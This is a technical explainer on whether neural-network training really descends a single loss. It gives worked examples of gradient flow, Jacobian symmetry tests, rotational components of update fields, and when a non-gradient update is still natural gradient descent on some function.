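# Does training a neural network always minimise one loss? How to tell, and what follows when it does not

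## What it means to say that training minimises a loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. In the usual account, training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss, a single function that assigns a number to each setting of the parameters, with lower being better. This account is close to exact for a network that learns to label photographs from labelled examples, but it is partly or wholly wrong for several other widely used procedures. Engineers use the same words and nearly the same code for all of them, so readers can't tell from the vocabulary whether the account is accurate for a given procedure.

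### Parameters, loss and gradient

In their *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare a network's parameters to knobs that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They say a typical system of the time might have hundreds of millions of them. They begin with supervised learning, in which people supply examples, each an input paired with the correct output. An error function measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and the loss is the average error over the examples. The loss is written L(θ), where θ is the list of all the parameters. The examples stay the same throughout training, so L depends only on θ.

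The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is the list of its partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if one parameter increased slightly and the others stayed put. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, again and again:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. LeCun and colleagues picture the loss as a hilly landscape over the space of parameters, in which the negative gradient points in the direction of steepest descent.

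A model with one parameter can illustrate a training step. Suppose the model outputs the number w for every input, and the data contain two correct answers, 2 and 4. With squared error the loss is L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (w − 4)²], which equals (w − 3)² + 1. At w = 0 the loss is 10 and the gradient is −6. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves w to 0.6, and the loss falls to 6.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the gradient is zero and the loss is lowest, at 1.

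In a real network the gradient comes from backpropagation, which LeCun and colleagues describe as a practical application of the chain rule for derivatives. A network is a stack of layers, each a fairly smooth function of the one before. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, multiplying derivatives, until it has a derivative for every parameter.

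Averaging over the whole data set before every step would be slow, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), takes a step, and draws another batch. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives this method the central role in large-scale learning, where it finds that more conventional gradient-based techniques typically falter. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the steps match the full gradient only in expectation. In the example above, a batch holding only the answer 2 gives a gradient of −4 at w = 0, and a batch holding only the answer 4 gives −8; the average is the full gradient, −6. The noise persists even at the minimum, w = 3, where the two batches give gradients of 2 and −2. With a step size of 0.1, the next step lands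 on 2.8 or 3.2, and the loss rises from 1 to 1.04.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the rewards it collects by acting in an environment, rather than from a list of correct answers. Here the policy is a network that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. The return is the total reward over one episode, and the expected return, J(θ), is the probability-weighted average return over all the episodes that a policy with parameters θ might produce. The tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) gives the standard view that J is a scalar objective, which policy-gradient methods raise by gradient ascent. This is the same as gradient descent on the loss −J. Language models can be trained this way too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a last stage of training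 in which the model generates answers, a reward model fitted to human preferences rates them, and a reinforcement-learning optimiser uses the ratings to adjust the language model.

Unlike in the supervised case, the policy generates its own data, so the data change whenever θ changes. That alone doesn't invalidate the single-loss description. As long as the environment and the reward rule stay fixed, J(θ) still has one value for each θ and a gradient like any other smooth function.

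### Why the loss has to fall

Shrink the step size towards zero while increasing the number of steps to match, and gradient descent turns into a smooth motion known as gradient flow. Two lines are enough to show that the loss falls along it:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

dL/dt = ∇L(θ) · dθ/dt = −‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 0

The first line defines the flow and the second is the chain rule. A squared length cannot be negative, so the loss falls at every instant until the gradient is zero, where the motion stops. The argument holds for any system, not just neural networks, as long as L is differentiable, L stays the same throughout, and the motion is exactly minus the gradient of L. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) give the argument for a wider family of updates that first multiply the gradient by a matrix.

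Actual training takes finite steps, so it can differ from gradient flow. In the one-parameter example, gradient flow run for 0.1 units of time takes w from 0 to about 0.544, while a single step of size 0.1 takes it to 0.6. Two steps of size 0.05 reach 0.57, which removes about half the gap. For least-squares regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) gives an explicit bound on the gap that is proportional to the step size, over a fixed stretch of time and for small enough steps. For deep networks, *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) relates the closeness of the match to the curvature of the loss around the flow's path. It contains evidence of a close match in basic settings but treats the general question as open.

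Steps that are too large can raise the loss. From w = 0, a step of size 1.1 moves w to 6.6 and raises the loss from 10 to 13.96. Gradient flow can never raise the loss, so *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) attributes such rises in gradient descent to the finite step. An occasional rise in a training curve is therefore poor evidence that no loss exists, since step size or minibatch noise is usually enough to explain it.

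### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that training minimises a loss can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The *gradient claim* is that, at every setting of the parameters, the expected update is the step size times minus the gradient of one fixed function. The *descent claim* is looser and requires only that some fixed function of the parameters falls as training proceeds, whatever the exact direction of each step. The *minimiser claim* is that the finished network is at a minimum of that function.

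The two lines above show that the gradient claim implies the descent claim when steps are short, but the descent claim does not imply the gradient claim. For example, if two parameters spiral into the origin, their distance from it shrinks at every moment, yet no function has that spiral as its path of steepest descent in the ordinary sense, as a symmetry test on the derivatives of the update shows. Neural networks can behave in the same way. *Curl Descent* (2025) studies networks in which some neurons follow a learning rule with its sign flipped, which adds a component to the update that is not the gradient of any objective. When this component was small, the original solutions stayed stable and learning looked much like gradient descent. Beyond a critical strength, the solutions lost their stability. In some architectures, learning then became chaotic and performance collapsed. In others,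 the networks learned faster than under gradient descent because the weights climbed the loss for a while and so escaped saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some direction.

That last result shows that "falls as training proceeds" is ambiguous, because the loss ended lower but did not fall the whole time. Shoji and colleagues choose the looser reading and count a learning rule as effective if the loss is lower after a given period, even if it rose along the way. Only the stricter reading, that the loss falls at every moment, rules out cycles without further argument.

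The claim that the trained network is a minimiser requires more than either of the other claims. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) starts from the basic result that gradient descent converges to a local minimum under a broad range of conditions. A local minimum need not be the lowest one. Convergence also describes where gradient descent leads if it runs for ever, whereas a real run ends when the training budget runs out or, in the procedure that LeCun and colleagues describe, when the average loss stops decreasing, which can happen on a plateau. LeCun and colleagues expect large networks to meet a huge number of saddle points, and argue that it hardly matters at which of them training gets stuck, since almost all have very similar values of the loss. This is a good defence of the trained network's performance, but it does not show that the network is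 a minimiser.

Some losses have no minimum. For example, e^(−w) keeps falling towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network can get every training example right, this loss has no minimum either, because making the outputs more extreme always lowers it further. Even an exact minimum of the training loss is a minimum only on the training examples, so practitioners measure performance on a separate test set.

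Which claim is in doubt depends on the training procedure. The gradient claim is in doubt when a network learns from targets that it computes from its own estimates, and when practitioners depart from the textbook policy gradient. Once the gradient claim has failed, the descent claim is still open, and it bears on whether two competing networks, or an agent that plays against copies of itself, make lasting progress or cycle. Supervised training with long steps, noisy batches and modern optimisers still has a function L, but it is uncertain how closely the path follows L and where it stops. A model whose outputs alter its own future data can settle at a point that is not the best one available, even if every update was a correct gradient of the error on the data it had at the time. Predictions about how a trained system will behave tend to rely on the minimiser claim, which is the strongest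 claim and has the least support.

### What a single loss guarantees

Where the gradient claim holds and steps are short, training cannot cycle. If it left some setting of the parameters and later returned, the loss there would have to be lower than it was the first time, but the same parameters always give the same loss. Summing the second line of the derivation over time also shows that the total of ‖∇L‖² along the path equals the drop in the loss from start to finish. If the loss cannot go below zero, that total cannot exceed the starting loss, so the gradient cannot stay large indefinitely and training has to slow down.

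A single loss L also measures progress, so one can evaluate L on two saved copies of a network from the same run and know which is further along. Training without a single loss can lack such a measure. Letcher and colleagues point out that in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, neither network's loss is a useful guide to the quality of the images. They list other methods that optimise no single objective, including some forms of hierarchical reinforcement learning and of training by intrinsic curiosity, and note that cycles occur even in very simple cases.

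Rest points also become easier to classify. Where the gradient is zero, the second derivatives of L give the curvature in each direction. The point is a local minimum, which attracts nearby paths, if L curves upward in every direction, a maximum if it curves downward in every direction, and a saddle if it curves upward in some and downward in others. If the curvature is exactly zero in some direction, classifying the point can require higher derivatives. Nearby paths approach or leave along these directions without circling. An update that is not a gradient can have other types of rest point, including centres that the parameters orbit forever.

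### Functions named "loss" in code

You can't reliably tell from the program whether training minimises a loss. Nearly every training script computes a quantity named `loss`, differentiates it and takes a step, but researchers often design the update first and then look for an expression that makes the software produce it.

Policy gradients are the standard case. In OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching page on policy optimisation, the code multiplies the log-probability of each action taken by the return that followed, averages these products, and defines the loss as minus that average. This loss has the same gradient as −J when it is evaluated at the current parameters, on data that the current policy has just generated. After one step, the loss is no longer connected to J. OpenAI concludes that "The loss function means nothing" and warns that lowering it further on the same batch usually wrecks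 performance.

For example, a policy might choose between action A, with reward 0, and action B, with reward −2. If it picks each action half the time, the expected return is −1 and the average coded loss is −0.69. If it learns to pick A nine times in ten, the expected return improves to −0.2, but the average coded loss rises to −0.46.

In that case a true loss exists, but the code computes something else. In other cases, no such loss exists. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives*, a documentation page for a library that differentiates programs automatically, has a worked example of temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating future reward in which the target of each estimate contains another estimate by the same model. According to the page, the update "is not the gradient of any loss function". The code nevertheless contains a squared-error loss. Differentiating that loss in full gives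 the update (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) for the example's three parameters. The correct temporal-difference update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2), which moves the first parameter in the opposite direction. Programmers get this update by wrapping the target in a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity that depends on the parameters as a constant when differentiating.

Any update can be written in a program as the derivative of something named `loss`. Given any rule g(θ) for changing the parameters, even a pure rotation, we can apply a stop-gradient to g(θ), multiply the result by θ entry by entry, and sum the products. The software will then return g(θ) as the gradient of that sum. Whether an update is the gradient of a function therefore has to be judged from how the update itself varies with the parameters.

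## Testing whether an update is the gradient of anything

We can determine whether an update is the gradient of some function by listing everything that changes during training, writing the expected update as a function of those quantities, differentiating it, and comparing pairs of derivatives. An example with two parameters shows every step.

Take the loss L(a, b) = a²/2 + ab + b². Its gradient is (a + b, a + 2b). Now suppose a programmer puts a stop-gradient on b in the middle term. The middle term still contributes b to the first entry of the gradient but nothing to the second. The update becomes

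F(a, b) = (a + b, 2b)

and training moves along −F. The program prints the same loss values as before, but F is plainly not the gradient of L. It could still be the gradient of some other function that nobody wrote down.

### Writing the update as a field

Anything that training changes and that affects later updates belongs on the list. Besides the network's weights, this can include the weights of a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first, an optimiser's running averages, and data that the model itself produces. Leaving something out can make a procedure pass the test when it would fail with the full list. For example, if the update of a is a + b and we leave b off the list, treating it as a fixed number, the update is the derivative of a²/2 + ab. A list with one entry always passes, because every continuous update of a single parameter is the derivative of its own integral.

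A schedule can also change the loss during a run. If a programmer raises the weight of a penalty term halfway through, the updates in each half may follow the gradient of a fixed function, but no single fixed function has a gradient that matches the updates throughout the run.

The next step is to fix the parameters and average the update over all sources of randomness, including the minibatch, any injected noise and the actions a policy samples. If the parameters affect the probabilities of these draws, the average has to use the probabilities at that setting. Doing this at every setting gives the update field F, which maps parameters to the expected update. A function φ with ∇φ = F is a potential of F, and a field that has a potential is a gradient field.

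### Comparing the cross derivatives

The Jacobian J of the field is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ, the rate at which the ith entry of the update changes as the jth parameter rises. The gradient of L has a symmetric Jacobian, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The Jacobian of F has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), so it is not symmetric.

If F had a potential φ, then ∂φ/∂a = a + b and ∂φ/∂b = 2b. Differentiating the first equation with respect to b gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to a gives 0. These are the two off-diagonal entries of F's Jacobian. Both would have to equal the mixed second derivative of φ, because the order of differentiation makes no difference for a function with continuous second derivatives. Since they differ, F has no potential.

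The same argument works for any number of parameters. If F = ∇φ, then

∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂²φ/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ = ∂²φ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ

so the Jacobian of a smooth gradient field is symmetric at every point, and a single asymmetric point rules out every smooth potential. One might still hope for a potential too rough for the theorem on mixed derivatives. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, close that gap. If F has continuous derivatives, any differentiable function whose gradient is F automatically has continuous second derivatives, so the theorem applies to it. They use the test to show that a common policy-gradient update need not be the gradient of anything, a result that belongs to the section on policy gradients.

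A Jacobian that is asymmetric at even one point proves that an update is not a gradient, but showing that it is a gradient requires symmetry at every point. The smallest network in *Curl Descent* has two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product should reach a target s. With the sign of one neuron's learning rule flipped, the cross derivatives of the update are s − 2w₁w₂ and 2w₁w₂ − s. These are equal only where both are zero, on the curve w₁w₂ = s/2. A researcher who tested only a point on that curve would find a symmetric Jacobian, even though the update has no potential.

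You can't tell whether an update is a gradient by checking whether the losses conflict. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one player controls x and minimises x² + y², while the other controls y and minimises −(x² + y²). Their losses are exactly opposed, yet the joint update field is (2x, −2y), the gradient of x² − y².

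### From a symmetric Jacobian back to a potential

The converse holds under a condition on the domain: if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere on a domain without holes, the field has a potential. When the domain is the whole parameter space, we can write the potential down by adding up the field along the straight line from the origin to θ:

φ(θ) = ∫₀¹ F(tθ) · θ dt

To check that this works, differentiate with respect to θᵢ:

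∂φ/∂θᵢ = ∫₀¹ [Fᵢ(tθ) + t Σⱼ θⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ(tθ)] dt

By symmetry, we can replace ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ with ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ. The bracket is then the derivative of tFᵢ(tθ) with respect to t, so the integral is Fᵢ(θ), as required.

The formula returns L when applied to the gradient (a + b, a + 2b). When applied to F, it returns a²/2 + ab/2 + b², whose gradient is (a + b/2, a/2 + 2b) rather than F.

*Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) states that a field has a potential exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric, without any condition on the domain. This is correct for a field defined at every setting of the parameters, but it can fail when the field is undefined somewhere. For example, the field (−b, a)/(a² + b²) is undefined at the origin. Its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere else, but the field circles the origin, so it has no potential on the rest of the plane.

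A hole here is anything that prevents a loop from shrinking to a point inside the domain. Removing one point from a plane makes a hole, but removing one from three-dimensional space does not, because a loop can slip past it. A network layer that divides a weight vector by its length is undefined where that vector is zero, but this makes no hole if the vector has three or more entries. Holes are therefore rarely a concern for large networks. Kinks, where F has no derivative, are more common and come up in supervised training.

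### Going round a loop

An equivalent test, which uses no derivatives of F, is whether the work done by F is zero around every closed loop in parameter space. The work along a path is the sum, over short pieces of the path, of the component of F along the path times the length of the piece. If F = ∇φ, the work equals φ at the end minus φ at the start, so it is zero for every closed loop. Conversely, if the work is zero for every closed loop, the work from a fixed starting point to θ is the same along every path, and as a function of θ it is a potential for F.

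Take the unit square, anticlockwise from the origin, with points written as (a, b):

| Side | Work done by ∇L | Work done by F |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Whole loop | 0 | −1 |

F has no potential, because a potential would have to be 1 lower at the end of the trip than at the start, and the two are the same point. The stop-gradient removed the contribution that made the second side cancel the others.

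By Green's theorem, the work round a loop in the plane equals the integral of ∂F₂/∂a − ∂F₁/∂b over the enclosed area. In the example, that difference is 0 − 1 at every point and the square has area 1, so the work is again −1. Comparing cross derivatives is therefore equivalent to running the loop test on very small loops, and it can miss work done round a larger loop that encloses a hole in the field's domain. For example, the field (−b, a)/(a² + b²) has equal cross derivatives everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined, yet it does work 2π on a loop round the origin.

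Training can converge without cycling even when the total around the loop is non-zero. The test moves the parameters round a square, a route that training would never take by itself. Under −F, b decays to zero on its own and a follows it. The failed test refutes only the claim that F is a gradient. Under a different metric, following −F is steepest descent, as the next section shows.

### Splitting the Jacobian in two

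A field that fails the test may fail slightly or badly. Balduzzi and colleagues and, in a longer treatment, Letcher and colleagues separate the part of the Jacobian that is compatible with a potential from the part that isn't. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix in exactly one way:

J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The antisymmetric half A is the rotational part. In the example, S has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 2), and A has rows (0, 1/2) and (−1/2, 0).

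The name comes from A's effect on a small displacement v. Because v · Av is always zero, A changes the update only at right angles to v. Any pull towards a rest point or push away from it comes from S. In a game, several sets of parameters each follow their own loss. Letcher and colleagues call it a potential game if A is zero everywhere and a Hamiltonian game if S is zero everywhere.

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, object that the Jacobian of a vector field depends on the coordinates and has no geometric meaning of its own. A change of units shows this. Plain gradient descent on L moves a at the rate −(a + b) and b at the rate −(a + 2b). If the second parameter is recorded as c = b/2, the same motion follows the negative of the field (a + 2c, a/2 + 2c), whose Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (1/2, 2). This Jacobian is not symmetric,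 so the field now has a rotational part, although the parameters follow the same path and L falls just as fast. Giving each parameter its own learning rate has a similar effect.

Letcher and colleagues partly address this. They prove that the split survives orthogonal changes of coordinates (rotations and reflections), and they note in their appendix that they implicitly use the Euclidean metric. Once we fix a metric, the rotational part is well defined. The gradient claim concerns ordinary gradient descent with one step size, so the right coordinates for it are the numbers that the program stores and updates. But the size of A also depends on the choice of coordinates, and a large value may reflect only a poor choice of units.

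Legacci and colleagues also object that splitting the Jacobian does not in general split the field. Given a game, one usually can't find a potential game and a Hamiltonian game whose fields add up to it. A short calculation shows how restrictive such a sum would be. Suppose a smooth field has an antisymmetric Jacobian everywhere, and write Tᵢⱼₖ for the derivative of ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ with respect to θₖ. Swapping the first two indices changes the sign of T, by antisymmetry. Swapping the last two changes nothing, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Alternating the swaps gives

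Tᵢⱼₖ = −Tⱼᵢₖ = −Tⱼₖᵢ = Tₖⱼᵢ = Tₖᵢⱼ = −Tᵢₖⱼ = −Tᵢⱼₖ

so T is zero and the Jacobian is constant. On the whole parameter space, then, a field splits into a gradient field and a purely rotational one only if A is the same matrix everywhere.

F meets this condition because it is linear, and it splits into (a + b/2, a/2 + 2b) and (b/2, −a/2). The two-weight network from *Curl Descent* doesn't meet it, because the entries of its A, ±(s − 2w₁w₂), vary with the weights.

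Other decompositions apply to the field itself. The classical one is Helmholtz's theorem, which writes a field as a gradient plus a part with zero divergence, meaning that the diagonal entries of its Jacobian sum to zero. As Legacci and colleagues state it, the theorem requires the field to shrink faster than the inverse square of the distance from the origin, whereas F grows with distance. A field with zero divergence also need not be purely rotational. For example, (2x, −2y) has zero divergence but is a gradient. In *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) repeat the objection to the Jacobian split and construct two decompositions of the field for games with continuous parameters. They assume that the squares of each loss and of its first and second derivatives have finite integrals over the whole parameter space, which excludes even the quadratic L.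 For neural networks, the Jacobian split is therefore best used as a local measurement. At one setting of the parameters, it shows how much of the nearby change in the update could not come from any potential.

### Measuring the rotational part of a large network

A network with a billion parameters has a Jacobian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Fortunately, automatic differentiation can multiply the Jacobian by a vector without forming it. A Jacobian-vector product gives Jv, the change in the update when the parameters move slightly along v. A vector-Jacobian product gives Jᵀv, by working backwards through the program. If J is symmetric, the two agree for every v. Otherwise they differ by

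Jv − Jᵀv = 2Av

We can estimate the overall size of A by averaging ¼‖Jv − Jᵀv‖² over random vectors v whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal odds. The expected value is exactly ‖A‖², the sum of the squared entries of A. This applies Hutchinson's trace estimator, which *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) uses to estimate the same quantity for the Jacobian of a network's internal dynamics.

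For F and v = (1, 1), Jv is (2, 2) and Jᵀv is (1, 3). Their difference is (1, −1), which has squared length 2, so the estimate is 2/4 = 0.5. The exact value is also 0.5, because A has two nonzero entries of size 1/2 and their squares sum to 0.5. In higher dimensions the estimates vary from one vector to the next, and the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of vectors.

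Dividing by ‖J‖² makes the result easier to interpret, because the ratio is 0 for a symmetric Jacobian and 1 for an antisymmetric one. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) defines this ratio to study image generators. For F, ‖J‖² is 6 and the ratio is 1/12. Computing the ratio exactly takes one backward pass per dimension, whereas estimating it takes only a modest number of random vectors. Letcher and colleagues compute both products for a single vector as part of a training algorithm, and put the computation for the pair at two rounds of backpropagation. A check with ten random vectors would then take about twenty rounds.

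To test only whether A is zero, one vector is usually enough. If the Jacobian J is symmetric, then Jv = Jᵀv for every v, up to rounding error, so any clear difference proves that J is asymmetric at that point. Agreement at a few points along one training run is weaker evidence, because J may be asymmetric elsewhere.

It is important to compare the two vectors themselves, because v · Jv can't reveal rotation: v · Av is zero for any antisymmetric A. *Divergence-Suppressing Couplings for Rectified Flow* (2026) uses the same kind of random vector to estimate the divergence of a field from v · Jv, at one backward pass per vector.

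When training code can't be differentiated a second time, finite differences can be used instead. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) approximates Jv for an image generator by evaluating the generator at two nearby inputs and dividing the change in output by the step ε, with ε = 0.1. The same method works on an update field, but it gives Jv and not Jᵀv. For two random vectors u and v, u · Jv − v · Ju equals 2u · Av, so three evaluations of the update (at θ, θ + εu and θ + εv) are still enough to detect a rotational part. The result is noisier than comparing Jv with Jᵀv directly.

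Stop-gradients can make the test give the wrong result. If we differentiate the example's update with automatic differentiation, the software still treats the stopped b as a constant and returns 0 instead of 1 for the derivative of a + b with respect to b. The computed Jacobian, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), is therefore symmetric, and the update appears to pass a test it should fail. One remedy is to write the loss as a function of two copies of the parameters, one live and one stopped, take the gradient with respect to the live copy, and then set the copies equal and differentiate that gradient through both. Finite differences avoid the problem because they rerun the update with the new value of b.

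### Sampling noise and rotation

The test concerns the expected update, but a program can only sample that update, and sampling noise can be mistaken for rotation. Suppose two batches each have a quadratic loss, and their Jacobians have rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and rows (1, 2), (2, 2). Both Jacobians are symmetric, and their average is the Jacobian of ∇L. If we take v = (1, 1) and compute Jv on the first batch and Jᵀv on the second, we get (1, 2) and (3, 4). The resulting estimate of ‖A‖² is 2, which is four times the true value for F, even though this procedure has no rotation.

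Using the same batch for both products, Jv and Jᵀv, removes this error whenever each batch's update is a gradient. If the Jacobians of single batches are asymmetric by chance, the squared difference is still too large on average. In that case, one can compute Jv − Jᵀv on two independent batches with the same v and take the dot product of the two results. A quarter of this dot product has the right mean, because the errors in the two differences are independent and average to zero.

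Noise can only inflate the squared estimate, but holding the data fixed can hide real rotation. Nota and Thomas trace the possible asymmetry of their update to the policy's influence on which situations occur. Holding the distribution of situations fixed leaves a symmetric derivative, so differentiating on a stored batch of episodes would miss the asymmetry.

A method for training language models shows noise and rotation side by side. Evolution strategies score many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move the weights towards the perturbations that did well, with no backpropagation. EGGROLL, a 2026 version, saves memory traffic by perturbing each weight matrix with a low-rank random matrix, often the product of one random column and one random row. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, write its expected update as

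g(W) = (1/σ) × the average of Z f(W + σZ)

where f is the score to maximise, Z the random perturbation and σ its size. If the entries of Z are independent Gaussian numbers, g is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of f. For low-rank Z it need not be the gradient of anything. Kaya and Hashemi prove that g has a potential for every score made of finitely many sine and cosine waves, at every σ, only if the distribution of Z is the same in all directions, and low-rank products don't satisfy this.

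They also construct a score on 2 × 2 matrices for which the expected update, with rank one and a σ large enough that the score changes a great deal over that distance, pushes the weights away from a strict local maximum. On quadratic scores the update is the exact gradient at every rank and every σ, and for smooth scores the leading error due to low rank is proportional to σ² divided by the rank. The counterexample therefore shows that this failure can happen, but it is weak evidence that language-model runs suffer from it. Their main analysis also leaves out standardising scores across the population, which EGGROLL normally does and which they treat separately.

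Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a matrix 4,096 wide and a score that is linear over the range of the perturbations, rank-one perturbations raise the variance of the update by only 0.098% over full Gaussian ones. A larger population reduces this variance but doesn't change the asymmetry, which is in the average update. Only a smaller σ or a higher rank reduces the asymmetry.

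## Looking for another function when the test fails

The field F = (a + b, 2b) failed the symmetry test, so training along −F is not ordinary gradient descent on any function of a and b. It becomes ordinary gradient descent after a change of coordinates. Set p = a − b and q = b. Training changes a at the rate −(a + b) and b at the rate −2b, so p changes at the rate −(a + b) + 2b = −p, and q at the rate −2q. This is gradient descent on p²/2 + q², which in the original parameters is

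φ(a, b) = (a² − 2ab + 3b²)/2

This function falls along every training path at the rate p² + 4q². So the gradient claim is false for this update, but the descent claim is true.

### Steepest descent in another metric

We can keep a and b and change how we measure distance. A metric is a symmetric positive definite matrix M, possibly varying with the parameters, that gives a small step d the squared length d · Md. Among all small steps of a fixed length, the one that lowers a function V the most points along −M⁻¹∇V. Training in that direction is called natural gradient descent, and it is ordinary gradient descent when M is the identity matrix. Many writers use the name only for the Fisher metric, but here it covers all metrics.

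In the coordinates p and q, a step that changes a by x and b by y has squared length (x − y)² + y², or x² − 2xy + 2y². The matching metric M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying F by it gives

MF = (a + b − 2b, −(a + b) + 4b) = (a − b, −a + 3b) = ∇φ

so F = M⁻¹∇φ, and training along −F is natural gradient descent on φ.

We could also have found M without guessing the coordinates. For a constant M, the field MF is a gradient exactly when its Jacobian, MJ, is symmetric. Here J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the symmetric matrices M that satisfy this condition are those with rows (m, −m) and (−m, n). They are positive definite when n > m > 0. Each such choice of m and n gives a different function, (ma² − 2mab + (2n − m)b²)/2, so neither M nor the function is unique.

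From here on, training is *scalar-reducible* in the strict sense if it descends one fixed function in the ordinary metric, and in the weak sense if it descends one fixed function in some other metric. Training along −F is scalar-reducible only in the weak sense.

### From a falling function to a metric

A Lyapunov function is a function V of the parameters that falls along every training path until the path reaches a rest point. In symbols, ∇V · F > 0 wherever F is not zero. Natural gradient descent on V satisfies this condition because ∇V · M⁻¹∇V is positive whenever ∇V is not zero.

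Shoji and colleagues prove the converse: if an update lowers V, some metric makes it steepest descent on V. Their metric is

M = ∇V∇Vᵀ/(∇V · F) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ, one fewer than the number of parameters, span all the directions at right angles to F. Multiplying M by F removes the second term and turns the first into ∇V, so MF = ∇V. To see that M is positive definite, take any step x. Its squared length is (x · ∇V)²/(∇V · F) plus the sum of the (x · uᵢ)², and none of these terms is negative. The sum is zero only if x is a multiple of F, and then the first term is positive unless x is zero. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric with MF = ∇V has this form.

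Twelve years earlier, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved a version for differential equations on curved spaces in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012). As above, "strict" means the function falls everywhere except at rest points. The theorem provides the metric everywhere except at the rest points.

Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, restates the construction so that its geometry is clear. The construction starts from any metric and keeps its lengths along the level set of V, the surface through θ on which V is constant. It then defines F to be perpendicular to that surface, with squared length ∇V · F. The steepest direction in any metric is perpendicular to the level set, so F is the steepest direction in the new metric by construction.

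How much the new metric distorts distance depends on the angle ψ between the update and the negative gradient of V. The usual measure is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of M to the smallest, which is 1 when M is a multiple of the identity. Shoji and colleagues show that the least condition number of any suitable metric is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

This is 5.8 at 45 degrees, 13.9 at 60 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. At 90 degrees V stops falling and no metric exists. The same construction works for finite steps on a smooth loss if the steps are small enough. Where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the paper's bound on the step size shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

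### What can go wrong at a rest point

The programmer's original loss, L = a²/2 + ab + b², also decreases along −F away from the origin, since ∇L · F = (a + 2b)² + b² is positive there. The update with the stop-gradient is therefore natural gradient descent on L everywhere except the origin. At (t, 0), the update field is (t, 0) and the gradient of L is (t, t). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the least distorting metric has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3). At (0, t), both vectors are (t, 2t), so the least distorting metric is the identity. These two metrics stay the same however small t is, so the least distorting metric has no limit at the origin.

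No other choice of metric does better for L. Close to a rest point at the origin, F is approximately Jθ and ∇V is approximately Hθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V. If MF = ∇V and M is continuous, then MJ = H at the rest point. When J is invertible, this leaves only one candidate:

M = HJ⁻¹

For L, this matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1/2). It is not symmetric, so it is not a metric. For φ, the formula gives the metric with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

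*Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points* (Bílý, 2014) examines when the 2012 metric extends continuously to a rest point. *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) gives conditions for a smooth metric. Suppose V's only rest point is a minimum where H is invertible. If V falls everywhere else and HJ⁻¹ is symmetric and positive definite at the minimum, a metric exists on the whole space, with one derivative fewer than F and ∇V.

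The formula also gives a test that needs no candidate function. If MJ = H, then J = M⁻¹H, the product of a positive definite matrix and a symmetric one. J then has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix M^(−1/2)HM^(−1/2), so its eigenvalues are all real. Bárta concludes that if J is invertible at a rest point and has an eigenvalue that is not real, no continuous metric near that point makes the update a gradient of any twice-differentiable function. Real eigenvalues are necessary but not sufficient. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, but it fails because it is not diagonalisable and M⁻¹H always is.

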